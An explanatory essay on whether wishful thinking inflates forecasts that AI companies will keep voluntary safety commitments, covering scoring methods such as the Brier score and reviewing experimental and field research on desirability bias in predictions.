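# Desirability bias in forecasts of whether AI governance commitments will be kept

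## What the question is and how an answer could be measured

AI companies and governments have made many public promises about AI safety, such as letting outsiders test a model or reporting serious incidents. Most of these are voluntary commitments, which no law enforces. It is therefore uncertain whether anyone will keep them, and people who follow the subject make forecasts about it. Some of these forecasters want the commitments to be kept because they favor cooperative AI governance, in which companies and governments limit the dangers of AI by agreeing on common rules and following them. The question is whether these forecasters overestimate compliance and, if so, whether they do so because they want it. Psychologists have studied wishful prediction since at least the 1930s, mostly with card draws, sports and elections. No study seems to have measured how much forecasters value cooperation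 and then scored their forecasts of AI commitments, so for now any answer rests on evidence from related cases.

### A promise someone might forecast

On December 3, 2026, representatives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) met with President Trump's AI task force. The White House said the companies had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledge is voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, 2026) calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to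 a company that misses them.

A question such as whether Nvidia will hire its auditor in time needs resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether the event counts as having happened, before anyone can put a number on it. Without them, two people who answer "80%" and "40%" may have different questions in mind. The criteria have to specify, for example, whether a signed contract counts if the company never announces it, and whether an accounting firm counts if it already checks the company's books and now takes on model safety too. They also have to specify whether the question concerns one company or all six. If each company had an independent 80% chance of complying, the chance that all six would comply would be 0.8^6, or about 26%. The chances are surely not independent, since the companies signed the same accord and watch each other, so the true figure would probably be between 26%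 and 80%.

Some promises are worded so loosely that forecasters can hardly be asked whether they will be kept. In the same White House statement, the companies said that they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance. A company can miss that date and still truthfully report that it aimed to meet it.

The auditor deadline is part of a pledge to a government, the September 2026 Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball (2026) reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism for it. Summit pledges are declarations that governments and companies sign together at an international meeting. One example is the Paris Call of November 9, 2026, for which *Paris Declaration on AI safety and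 security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies. Safety frameworks are policies that companies write for themselves, setting out how they will test for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023 and revised several times since.

### Scoring the forecast

A forecast can be an outcome prediction, which is a yes or no answer to a question such as whether Nvidia will hire the auditor. It can also be a likelihood judgment, which gives a degree of confidence, such as 80%. The difference matters because in experiments, wishes have affected yes-or-no predictions much more reliably than stated probabilities. Probabilities are also easier to score fairly, because a wrong "yes" doesn't show whether the person was nearly certain or guessing.

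Nobody can grade a single probability as right or wrong. Even if a forecaster is right to give a promise an 80% chance of being kept, the company should be expected to break it one time in five. Researchers can instead check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. They usually sort forecasts into bins by probability and compare the probabilities in each bin with how often its events happened. In *Brier score composition*, van Gelder (2015) works through seven forecasts. All three events given probabilities in the 70–79% range happened, as did two of the four in the 60–69% range. So this forecaster was too low in the upper bin and too high in the lower one, although with so few cases per bin either gap could easily be luck.

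The most direct measure of whether people expect too much compliance is the signed error, which is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). If someone gives an 80% chance that a company will keep a promise, the signed error is +0.8 if the company breaks it and −0.2 if the company keeps it. Averaged over many promises, the signed error equals the average forecast minus the share of promises kept. A positive average means overprediction, which is forecasting that something will happen more often than it does, whatever the cause.

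The average signed error has a weakness, which is that opposite mistakes cancel. Someone who gives 100% to every promise that companies later break and 0% to every one they keep is as wrong as a person can be, and if companies keep half, that person's average signed error is zero. The Brier score avoids this by squaring each error before averaging. In the notation of University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, with f for the forecast, o for the outcome and N for the number of forecasts:

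Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. An 80% forecast that a company will keep its promise scores 0.8² = 0.64 if the company breaks it. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

| Forecast that the company keeps its promise | Signed error if it does | Brier score if it does | Signed error if it does not | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.2 | 0.04 | +0.8 | 0.64 |
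| 50% | −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| 20% | −0.8 | 0.64 | +0.2 | 0.04 |

The Brier score squares the errors so that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p and states f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term does not depend on f, and the second is smallest, at zero, when f equals p. If the score used absolute errors instead, a person who believes 60% would get the best expected score by stating 100%.

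The same formula shows why a modest bias is hard to detect. A wish that raises a forecast from an unbiased 60% to 80% adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the expected score, while the score on any one promise will be either 0.04 or 0.64, depending on what the company does. That variation hides the bias until there are dozens of promises. The Brier score also doesn't show the direction of an error. As the table shows, undue faith in a promise the company breaks and undue suspicion of one it keeps both score 0.64, so a study of overprediction needs the signed error as well.

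### Three claims, one set of numbers

"Supporters of AI governance are wishful about compliance" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another. An example with invented figures helps separate them. Suppose that companies and governments keep half of their promises. Beforehand, supporters of cooperative governance put the chance that a promise will be kept at 75% on average, and everyone else puts it at 65%.

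One claim is that the forecasts are too high. With these figures they are, by 25 percentage points among supporters and 15 among the rest. Both groups would have scored better by forecasting 50% every time. To establish that forecasts are too high, a researcher needs forecasts recorded before the deadline, resolution criteria fixed in advance, and outcomes for a fair number of promises. By the usual two-standard-error rule of thumb, it takes about 16 independent promises to distinguish a 25-point error from chance, and about 45 for a 15-point error. Six companies facing one deadline under one accord count as far fewer than six independent promises.

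Overprediction alone does not show that a forecaster's wishes influenced the forecast. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007), a review of experiments on wishful thinking, lists several ways people can become too optimistic for reasons unrelated to their desires. They may lack information, or they may use a probability scale in a way that raises all their answers, for welcome and unwelcome events alike. A forecaster who has never looked up how often companies keep AI governance commitments could give a 75% chance that one will be kept without caring about the outcome.

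A different claim is that people who want compliance forecast more of it. In the example, supporters forecast 75% on average and everyone else 65%, a gap of 10 points. Krizan and Windschitl call such an association the preference–expectation link. Testing for it requires a measure of what people want and their forecasts of the same promises. It doesn't require outcomes, so a researcher could run the study before any auditor deadline passes. For the same reason, the link cannot show whose forecasts are wrong. If companies kept 75% of their promises, the gap would still be 10 points, but the supporters' forecasts would be right on average and everyone else's would be too low.

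A further claim is that wanting the outcome causes the higher forecast. This is desirability bias, or wishful thinking: a change in how likely a person thinks an outcome is, caused by wanting or not wanting it. It might explain all of the 10-point gap or none of it. Supporters might have read different things about the companies, which shaped both their hopes and their forecasts. Or people might come to favor voluntary agreements because they already expect companies to honor them. Desire could even raise supporters' forecasts by more than 10 points, if they follow the subject closely and know of more broken pledges than other people do, since that knowledge would partly offset the bias.

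Krizan and Windschitl (2009), in *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, think survey data could in principle untangle this, but only with great difficulty, because the researcher would have to rule out reverse causation and control for what people know as well as how much. They prefer experiments that vary the desirability of the outcome. For the auditor promise, a researcher could give all participants the same file on Nvidia, randomly assign each a bonus that pays out either if the company hires its auditor in time or if it does not, and ask for their forecasts. Any difference between the two groups' averages beyond chance would have to come from the bonus. But no experimenter can assign people a conviction about how the world should govern AI, and a small sum of money may be a poor substitute for one. A difference would therefore show that wishes can move forecasts of this kind, but not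 by how many points they move a committed supporter's forecast.

In the invented numbers, desire could account for more than the 10 points between the groups, because the 65% group may not be neutral. Few people actively want AI companies to break safety promises. If the comparison group also wants compliance, only less strongly, then wishful thinking could explain part of its 15-point error.

### Wishful forecasts and other motivated thinking

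Desirability bias is a form of motivated reasoning, which is thinking in which a person's goals affect how they reach a conclusion. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, separates accuracy goals, where the person wants the right conclusion, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular one. Kunda argues that people with a directional goal draw the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search their memory for support without noticing how selective the search is. A supporter of the White House accord might think first of the pledges that companies honored and only later, if ever, of the ones they dropped.

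Krizan and Windschitl accept the strong evidence for motivated reasoning in general, but they treat wishful forecasting as a separate problem because events can prove a forecast wrong. People seldom face such a check when they judge their own character or the fairness of a test they failed. Forecasters usually know that the outcome will test their predictions, which may restrain wishful thinking. It may even reverse the effect, since some people lower their expectations to avoid disappointment or keep quiet about their hopes for fear of jinxing the result.

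This argument applies to some AI commitments better than others. The auditor promise has a deadline, but in the Paris Call developers promise to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and there will never be a day when everyone agrees that a company has failed to do so. A forecaster therefore has less reason to fear being proved wrong about that promise. Somebody must also decide whether the company kept it, and that decision is open to motivated reasoning. If supporters judge generously, they will count too many promises as kept, which will bring the recorded outcomes closer to the forecasts and make overprediction look like good calibration.

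A hopeful forecast can be sensible when the forecaster has some power over the result. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, and is right to expect better chances because of it. Krizan and Windschitl therefore reserve the term desirability bias for outcomes that the forecaster does not control. The executive who will sign the auditor's contract can cite the wish as a reason for saying 95%, but an outsider with the same wish and information cannot. The executive may still overrate their influence, but that is an error about control and needs a different test. Officials and campaigners who can press the companies have some influence, so a study that groups them with onlookers could mistake influence for bias.

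### Valuing cooperation and trusting companies

People who want companies to keep their promises do not necessarily expect them to. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained after the Paris Call that the text lacked teeth. The complaint does not give a probability that companies will keep their commitments, but a group whose hopes had inflated its expectations would be unlikely to make it. Conversely, an investor might trust Nvidia to do whatever it has signed and still think the accord a waste of time.

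Psychologists have a standard measure for something close to the first attitude. Social value orientation sorts people into "pro-social" types, who put the group's interests first, and "pro-self" types, who put their own first. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a review of research on shared resources, found it to be the most studied trait in that field. *Interbrain Synchrony in the Expectation of Cooperation Behavior*, a brain-imaging study, draws on earlier work suggesting that pro-social people expect more cooperation from a partner than pro-self people do, and that trust in others is a separate source of the same expectation. This makes a preference–expectation link among supporters of AI governance plausible but is not strong evidence for it, because a person could share fairly with a partner without wanting six corporations to hire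 auditors, or the reverse.

Researchers studying AI commitments would do better to ask people directly how much they want a given company to keep a given promise, and to ask about trust separately. Trust can't be used as a measure of desire, because trusting a company to keep its word is already close to forecasting that it will. If a survey measured only trust, the answers would correlate strongly with forecasts of compliance, but mostly because the two questions measure the same thing.

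## What experiments show about desire and prediction

Since the 1950s, psychologists have run dozens of experiments in which they give people a reason to want a particular outcome, usually a small prize, when nobody would otherwise care about the result, such as which card is drawn from a deck. These experiments are the main reason to think that wishes affect yes-or-no predictions more than they affect the probabilities people state.

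### Drawing a marked card

The standard procedure goes back to Marks, who tested children in 1951. As Krizan and Windschitl describe it, Marks showed each child several pairs of card packs. Both packs in a pair held the same share of picture cards, which ranged from 10% to 90% across pairs, and Marks told the child the share. Drawing a picture card won the child a point with one pack and lost a point with the other. Before each draw, Marks asked whether the child expected a picture card.

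Both packs in a pair were equally likely to produce a picture card, so a child who ignored the points would have given the same answer for both. In the pair with 10% picture cards, almost half of the children expected a picture card when it would win them points, and none did when it would lose them points. Adults were less wishful. When Irwin repeated the experiment with undergraduates in 1953, 61% expected the marked card when it would win them points and 48% when it would lose them points.

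### Thirty experiments and an empty cell

For their 2007 review, Krizan and Windschitl collected experiments in which researchers varied how desirable an outcome was and participants had no control over it. They sorted the experiments by whether the event was due to chance, such as a card draw, or had other causes, such as a competition or a share price, and by whether participants predicted the outcome or judged its likelihood. Thirty experiments fell into three of the four resulting combinations, and none fell into the fourth.

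| Event | Type of answer | Experiments | Pooled effect (95% interval) | Samples pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Outcome prediction | 14 | Odds ratio 2.26 (1.89 to 2.71) | 12 |
| Chance | Likelihood judgment | 9 | g = 0.01 (−0.10 to 0.12) | 9 |
| Non-chance | Outcome prediction | 0 | None | 0 |
| Non-chance | Likelihood judgment | 7 | g = 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) | 5 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that wishes made no difference. A ratio of 2.26 means that if 40% of people predict a marked card when it would cost them money, about 60% predict it when it would win them money. The other measure, g, is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small. When Krizan and Windschitl converted both results for chance events to odds ratios, the ratio for likelihood judgments was 1.01, or practically no effect.

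One early objection was that a prize might change only what people said, since they had no reason to separate their real expectations from their hopes. Some later experimenters therefore urged participants to be accurate or paid them for accuracy. The odds ratio for outcome predictions was 2.09 in those experiments and 2.31 in the rest, a difference that chance could easily explain. With only 12 samples, the comparison can't rule out a modest benefit from rewarding accuracy.

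The lower half of the table matters most for AI commitments, because whether a company keeps a promise is not a random draw, but it is also the weaker half. Four of the seven experiments found a significant bias, and the individual effects ranged from −0.21 to 1.30. The largest came from Price, who in 2000 split people into two arbitrary dart-throwing teams and asked how likely one team's player was to beat the other's. People rated their own side's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. In Krizan and Windschitl's own trivia contest, people were too hopeful about their teammate's chances on easy topics, such as fast food chains, and too pessimistic on hard ones, such as baroque music. They seem to have thought mostly about the teammate and forgotten that the opponent would find the topic just as easy or hard.

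The pooled effect of 0.20 is also less certain than its interval suggests. The calculation assumes that all the experiments measured one true effect, but their results differ far more than they would if that were true. It also leaves out two experiments that found no significant bias, because their reports didn't contain enough information to compute an effect. A simple two-group experiment would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, and the five samples had 409 people in total.

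### Guessing in the hoped-for direction

In a card experiment, a prize can change what people predict without changing the probability they state. This is partly because someone who knows that four cards in ten are marked can answer "40%" without considering the prize. A yes-or-no question gives them no number to copy, and a marked card might well come up, so the prize can influence their answer.

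Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, proposed an explanation they call biased guessing. They think people judge the odds realistically but guess in the direction they hope when a prediction feels like a guess. They tested this idea against two other explanations. People who want a marked card to be drawn might see the evidence for it as stronger than it is, or they might need less evidence before they predict it.

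Their first experiment used a stricter version of the card procedure. Fifteen undergraduates each made predictions about 30 decks of ten cards. A computer told them whether a marking would win them $1, cost them $1 or do nothing. The experimenter who drew the cards did not know what the marking was worth, so could not hint at the hoped-for answer. Each correct prediction earned 25 cents. The students predicted the marking 69% of the time when it would win them $1, 50% when it was worth nothing and 38% when it would cost them $1.

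The effect was by far the largest for decks with five cards of each marking, where the students predicted a marking 90% of the time when they wanted it and 23% when they didn't. When only three of the ten cards had the marking, the figures were 13% and 0%. Biased guessing easily explains this difference. In an evenly split deck, both predictions have the same chance of earning the 25 cents, so a hopeful guess costs nothing. When only three of the ten cards have the desired marking, a hopeful guess is right 30% of the time instead of 70%, which costs 10 cents on average. It also requires the student to predict something they know to be unlikely.

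The second experiment used trivia questions, such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise. The dollar now depended on which answer was true, regardless of what the student predicted. The bias nearly vanished. The 39 students chose an answer 58% of the time when it would win them a dollar and 52% when it would cost them one, a difference that chance could explain. If wishes distorted how people weigh evidence, they should have had more effect on trivia answers than on predictions based on an exact count of cards. The researchers argue that someone who leans even slightly toward the lion would feel inconsistent answering "whale". But someone who knows that four cards in ten are marked can predict a marked card without any inconsistency, because such cards do come up.

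The third experiment therefore added questions where hardly anyone could tell which answer was likelier, such as whether Paris established its police force in 1667 or 1676. The bias returned on these questions, with 48% choosing an answer that would win them money and 31% choosing one that would cost them money. The easier questions again showed no significant bias. However, with only 30 students, the difference between the two sets of questions could have been due to chance, so this experiment is only weak evidence for biased guessing.

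The fourth experiment used cards again and compared the two types of answer. Some of the 46 students predicted which marking had come up, and the others marked a point on a line that ran from certainty of one marking to certainty of the other. Students in the first group predicted a marking 72% of the time when it won them money and 38% of the time when it lost them money. In the second group, the average position on the line moved by only 5 points out of 100, a difference just short of statistical significance.

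In the last experiment, 44 students answered on two lines for every deck, one for their "statistical assessment" and one for their "hunch or intuition". The assessments barely changed with the prize, but the hunches averaged 57 out of 100 when a marked card won money and 49 when it lost money. This is the most direct evidence for biased guessing, because the same people gave both answers about the same card.

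### Contests with real competitors

Card draws and trivia questions are very different from a company's decision about whether to hire an auditor. *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Windschitl, Miller and colleagues, reports experiments on somewhat closer events: toy-car races and a computer game between two robots. Like the trivia experiments, these belong in the cell that was empty in the 2007 review, because participants made yes-or-no predictions about events that were not pure chance.

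In the first study, 53 students were randomly assigned to a yellow or a blue team, handled each pair of cars and predicted which would win. When the cars looked evenly matched, the yellow team predicted a yellow win 75% of the time and the blue team 43%. When the blue car looked clearly faster, the figures were 10% and 2%. Across all the studies, the bias was large, at about 1.1 standard deviations, and larger when the evidence was balanced.

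The same studies count against one part of the biased-guessing account. The researchers expected more bias on tracks with random bumps and obstacles, where the slower car sometimes wins and any prediction is partly a guess. The obstacles made no significant difference in the car races, although randomness slightly increased the bias in the robot game. So far, bias has been linked more reliably to balanced evidence than to randomness.

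In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues tested whether asking about likelihood still reduces bias when people aren't given the odds. They showed 269 students the last minutes of a women's college basketball game. Each student was assigned a team by coin flip and promised a candy bar if that team won. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when the team in white was one point behind but had the ball. When asked which team would win, 75% of students named their own, compared with 49% when asked which team was more likely to win. Both questions had two possible answers, so a finer response scale can't explain why students showed less bias when asked about likelihood.

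The researchers then repeated the comparison with pictures from an obstacle race in which one runner led throughout and another stayed close behind. If a student's assigned runner won, the student got to rate animal memes or sports pictures afterward. If he lost, the student had to write about a time they had lost at something. The wording of the question mattered only for students assigned to the runner in second place. When asked to predict the winner, 82% of these students chose him, but only 44% did when asked who was more likely to win. Another group rated likelihood on a six-point scale, and 40% favored him, which was not significantly different from the 44%.

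These results changed the 2010 explanation, which was that the graded scale helped by removing the feeling of guessing. In the race, the graded scale added nothing, but the word "likely" helped. Park and colleagues think people hear "who will win?" partly as an invitation to share a hunch. In their small survey, people rated that question as asking more for a hunch than "who is more likely to win?", though the difference was modest.

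Some bias remained when students were asked about likelihood. In the race, 85% of students assigned to the leader called him more likely to win, compared with 56% of those assigned to his rival. The race students' wishes also affected the percentages they gave later in the session, but there was no significant effect among the basketball students. The race students had already picked a winner by then, so they may have chosen percentages to match.

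Professional forecasters can be just as inconsistent. Park and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Milkov in which many petroleum experts predicted that an exploration well would succeed even though they put its chance of success below 30%. The study shows that an expert's "yes" can be a poor guide to the probability the same expert would state, but it doesn't show that the experts' wishes caused the inconsistency.

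### Football fans with money at stake

Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, studied fans of professional American football, whose wishes are much stronger than those a candy bar creates. Every week of the 17-week 2008 season, fans predicted the winner and margin of each game. They could earn up to $3.50 a week, and earned less the further off their predictions were. The analysis covers the 386 fans who completed at least 14 of the weekly surveys.

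These fans picked their favorite team to win 69% of the time, but those teams won 50% of their games. Although each week brought an unambiguous result, the bias was as strong after four months as after four weeks. As the season went on, the fans got better at telling which games their favorite team might win, and their picks for it matched the results more closely, but they still expected it to win too many games.

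No experimenter assigned the fans their teams, so their picks might reflect something other than desire, such as supporting better teams or knowing more about their own. Massey and colleagues controlled for the bookmakers' expected margin, the teams' records, and how much each fan knew about and watched each team. Fans were still about 16 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was their favorite, compared with 19 points without the controls. Fans were also more optimistic in weeks when they reported wanting a win more. This last result is weaker evidence because fans rated their desire after making their predictions, and predicting a win may have made them want it more.

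In *Is Optimism Real?*, Simmons and Massey (2012) tested whether fans pick their favorite team only out of loyalty and would answer differently with more money at stake. They offered 770 fans either $5 or $50 for naming the winner of a single game. About half got a game involving their favorite team, and the rest got a game between two other teams. Among those predicting their favorite team's game, 81% picked that team to win when offered $5 and 76% when offered $50, a difference that could be due to chance.

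Because some of these fans supported the stronger team and had good reason to pick it, Simmons and Massey judged predictions against the bookmakers' favorite and compared partisans with neutral fans. The odds that a fan of the weaker team picked the stronger one were about a fifth of the odds for a neutral fan. Fans of both teams stayed optimistic even when a correct prediction would earn them $50.

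Simmons and Massey also looked at 313 people who seemed to believe their predictions. These people said they were extremely motivated to be accurate, genuinely believed their prediction, would be surprised to be wrong and gave their pick a better than 50% chance. The bias was smaller among them but still large. Any of them who picked the weaker team had put its chance above 50% when the bookmakers put it below, so wishful answers also appeared in probability estimates. Some may have chosen those numbers to justify a pick they had just made. Simmons and Massey acknowledge that a few fans probably answered out of loyalty, and that $50 may not be enough to settle whether fans believed their predictions.

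The order of the questions can matter too. In *Not by desire alone*, Russo and Corbin (2016) asked 708 baseball fans which team they wanted to win and how likely each team was to win, and varied which question came first. Some fans also worked on a puzzle about conflicting facts, meant to make them more eager to keep their beliefs consistent. These fans were more biased than those who had not done the puzzle when they stated their preference first, but less biased when they made their forecast first, apparently because they then made the forecast consistent with the facts about the game rather than with their preference. A survey that first asks whether people want AI companies to keep their promises could therefore produce some of the bias it is meant to measure.

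### Why other researchers found nothing

Bar-Hillel and Budescu called wishful thinking "elusive" in the title of a 1995 paper. Krizan and Windschitl report that in four of Bar-Hillel and Budescu's experiments, people judged the chance that a random draw would produce a particular color, with money at stake. None of the four showed a significant bias toward the hoped-for color, and two leaned toward pessimism. In another experiment, people whose lottery ticket depended on the outcome of an imaginary contest gave the hoped-for result a higher chance, but the effect was only 0.15 standard deviations. A similar experiment on whether the Dow Jones index would move by at least 20 points in a week showed no bias, though a $20 prize for the most accurate forecaster may have suppressed it. Bar-Hillel and Budescu later tested for the effect using World Cup football and reported that it was "still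 elusive".

Massey and colleagues suspect that prizes this small don't make anyone want an outcome badly enough. That can't be the whole explanation, because a candy bar was enough to produce a strong bias in predictions of the basketball game. The type of question is at least as plausible a cause. Bar-Hillel and Budescu asked for probabilities, while the football studies relied mainly on picks of a winner. Because the football studies combined strong wishes with the type of question that shows wishes most clearly, it's impossible to tell from them how much each contributed.

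The results for stated probabilities are consistent with a small effect that appears only in some settings. In Price's study of dart teams, stated probabilities shifted by 3 to 10 points without any prize. Klein found in 1999 that people gave a competitor better chances when that competitor's victory would earn them $15, but only if they had first learned that the competitor had won the opening round. People may need some evidence to support a hopeful forecast, and a random draw from a jar of beads offers very little.

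### Expecting the worst

Wanting an outcome can also make people more pessimistic about it. Krizan and Windschitl describe experiments by Shepperd and colleagues in which students short of money rated their chances of getting an extra bill from the university higher than better-off students did. In a related study, students thought they were more likely to test positive for an invented enzyme deficiency if the researchers described it as severe. Shepperd and colleagues call this bracing for loss. People lower their expectations so that bad news will hurt less, and they do it more as the news gets closer.

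In these studies, people braced only for bad news about themselves. A supporter of the White House accord doesn't lose money if Meta misses the auditor deadline, so most onlookers probably have little reason to brace. An official who staked a career on the accord has more reason to. If such officials do brace, their forecasts should drop as the deadline approaches, even if they learn nothing new about the companies.

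Caution can have a similar effect. Some researchers who find pessimistic forecasts attribute them to its being worse to be too hopeful than too gloomy. A safety campaigner might reason that if people wrongly trust a company, nobody will prepare for the harm, whereas wrongly doubting it only causes some embarrassment. That campaigner could badly want the company to comply and still give a low probability that it will.

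An average effect near zero is therefore hard to interpret, because it could mean that wishes do nothing or that they make some people more optimistic and others more pessimistic. Krizan and Windschitl argue that both effects can occur in one person, who pays more attention to the evidence for a hoped-for result and then lowers the stated forecast to avoid disappointment. They would rather see experiments that test each process separately than more that only compare averages.

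### What to expect when people forecast promises

None of these experiments involved promises by AI companies, so applying them to the auditor pledge is an extrapolation. Still, they suggest that a bias would be easiest to find when people are asked simply whether a company will keep its promise. Suppose a supporter of the accord thinks Nvidia has a 45% chance of hiring its auditor in time. If a reporter asks whether Nvidia will do it, the supporter may well say yes. If the reporter asks whether Nvidia is more likely to do it than not, the supporter is more likely to say no. Park and colleagues' obstacle race suggests that asking for a finer judgment of likelihood would not reduce the bias further, but researchers need percentages anyway to compute signed errors.

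Desire should influence forecasts most when a promise seems about as likely to be kept as broken. If a forecaster knows that companies almost always publish a certain kind of report on time, hope will barely change their forecast. But a forecaster who has read one encouraging statement and one discouraging one can predict the outcome they hope for without contradicting anything they believe.

Vague information should make predictions more wishful. In a 2014 experiment by Lench and colleagues, people learned that the chance of drawing a certain card was between 10% and 50%, or between 20% and 40%. The midpoint was 30% for both ranges, but people's predictions were more wishful with the wider one. Wishes can also change how people read words. Krizan and Windschitl cite a 1992 study by Cohen and Wallsten in which one participant described an outcome with a word such as "likely". Most of the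 people who read the description took it to mean a higher chance when the outcome would win them money. A pledge that companies "will aim to" do something is vague enough to be read in this way.

Experience may not remove the bias. The football fans stayed too hopeful all season despite seeing a clear result every week, whereas someone who follows AI pledges may see only a few deadlines a year and may be unable to tell who met them. The experiments could also understate the bias, since nearly all of them measured the effect of wishes formed only minutes earlier. A person who has supported cooperative governance for years has had much longer to collect reasons for hope, but also to see companies break their word.

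For the same reasons, polls about AI promises are easy to misread as probability estimates. If 80% of supporters say the companies will hire their auditors on time, they might all still put the chance close to 50%, with four in five guessing in the direction they hope.

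## How people with a stake forecast elections, climate pledges and party promises

Outside the laboratory, researchers have studied forecasts by voters, diplomats and economists, who often have a lasting stake in the outcome. Voters mostly expect their preferred candidate to win. When people forecast whether somebody will keep a promise, their expectations differ from their wishes more often. Climate experts have been confident that some governments will keep their pledges and doubtful about others. In most countries, people tend not to believe that politicians even try to keep their promises, although researchers find that governing parties at least partly keep more than half of them.

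### Voters and their favorite candidates

The best-known early figures come from the 1932 US presidential election. According to Krizan and Windschitl, Hayes found that 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. If people's preferences had no connection with their expectations, about the same share of each camp would have predicted a Roosevelt victory, but at most 27% of Hoover's supporters did. Both groups leaned toward the man they wanted, but because Roosevelt won, most of his supporters were right and most of Hoover's were wrong. Supporters of fringe candidates did not necessarily expect their candidate to win, so there are limits to what people will predict for a favorite.

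Granberg and Brent found the same pattern in every US presidential race from 1952 to 1980. The correlation between the candidate people planned to vote for and the one they expected to win ranged from .42 to .68. If the two camps were the same size and equally hopeful, those correlations would mean that 71% to 84% of voters expected their own candidate to win. The correlation was slightly weaker in years with a clear favorite, much as the students in the experiments were less wishful when the evidence pointed one way.

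Later elections look similar or more extreme. The day before the 2020 election, researchers promised people in an online survey a dollar for naming the winner. Among the 329 who preferred one of the two candidates, 82% of Donald Trump's supporters and 86% of Joe Biden's expected their candidate to win. The researchers asked some of them what a supporter of the other candidate would predict, and most said that this person would also expect their own side to win. *Partisan Wishful Thinking in Polarized Times* reports that nine in ten voters expect their candidate to win in today's presidential races, a far higher share than two decades ago, and attributes a sizable part of the increase to growing hatred of the other party.

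The voters surveyed in 2020 also gave each candidate a probability of winning, and these probabilities were almost as closely correlated with their preferences as their yes-or-no predictions were. This seems to conflict with the experiments, where people's wishes barely affected the odds they gave for a card draw. But the voters had just named a winner, which may have influenced the probabilities they gave. They also weren't randomly assigned a candidate to support, so desire is only one possible source of the correlation.

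Krizan and Windschitl mention the bandwagon effect, in which people come to prefer whoever they think will win, as one alternative explanation. A Hoover supporter in 1932 might also have lived mostly among other Hoover supporters and reasonably, though wrongly, assumed they were representative of the country.

Asking the same people several times can show whether preferences or expectations change first. *Wishful Thinking in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election* questioned young voters who had not committed to a candidate four times in the month before the vote. Over time, their preferences shaped their expectations, and not the other way around. The effect was larger among those who identified more strongly with a party, and it held after the researchers accounted for how popular people thought the candidates were. This makes the bandwagon effect an unlikely explanation for these voters,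 but other explanations remain possible. For example, a debate might win over a viewer, who then starts reading friendlier news and becomes more hopeful as a result.

Voters can also use forecasts to encourage each other. Yechiam and Zeif (2024) found in *Calling “Gevald”* that the forecasts people pass on to fellow supporters also tended to be favorable. Someone who campaigns for AI agreements has a similar reason to sound confident in public, so an anonymous forecast would be better evidence of what that person believes.

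### When wishes cancel out

A group of wishful voters can still produce a good forecast. Bright Line Watch's *America confronts the state of its politics in 2024* (2024) reported that 48% of Americans expected Trump to win and 52% expected Kamala Harris to win, while forecasters rated the race a toss-up. Nearly equal numbers intended to vote for each candidate, so the two sides' hopes roughly offset each other.

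The election-forecasting site PollyVote uses such answers to predict the vote. It cites a 2014 study by Graefe in which forecasts from voters' expectations had 51% less error than polls and 6% less than prediction markets. The site does not take the answers at face value. It converts them with a formula fitted to past elections, where V is the incumbent party's percentage of the two-party vote and E is the share of people who expect that party to win, from 0 to 1:

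V = 41.4 + 15.9 × E

The formula predicts that the incumbent party will get 49.4% of the vote if half of people expect it to win, and only 54.1% if 80% do.

Neither of these remedies is available for AI commitments. Hardly anyone hopes that Nvidia will fail to hire its auditor. If hope distorts forecasts of that promise, it will mostly push them in the same direction, so averaging more forecasts won't remove the error. The formula depends on decades of elections with known results, and a similar correction for AI pledges would need a long series of forecasts and outcomes.

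### Economists and investment managers

People who forecast for a living may also show this bias. Olsen (1997), in *Desirability Bias Among Professional Investment Managers*, studied American and Taiwanese managers because many finance scholars regarded their markets as among the least biased anywhere. Olsen concluded that the managers seemed to expect desirable outcomes too often and undesirable ones too rarely. Krizan and Windschitl, however, count the study only as evidence that preferences and expectations are linked, because Olsen did not vary what the managers wanted.

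In a more recent study, Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert used voter registrations, donations and partisan jobs to identify the political affiliations of economists in the Wall Street Journal's forecasting survey. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2025), Republican economists forecast 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more growth than Democratic ones when a Republican was president. Republican economists were also less accurate under Republican presidents, so they were probably not just better informed about their own party's policies.

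The survey names its forecasters, so they put their reputations at risk, but their forecasts still reflected their politics. This may not have been wishful thinking. An economist who overestimates how much Republican policies help growth might vote Republican for that reason, and would make the same error without any hopes for the president. The bias also appeared only in forecasts of growth, not in those of unemployment or inflation, and economists who simply wanted their president to succeed would presumably have hoped for good news about jobs and prices too.

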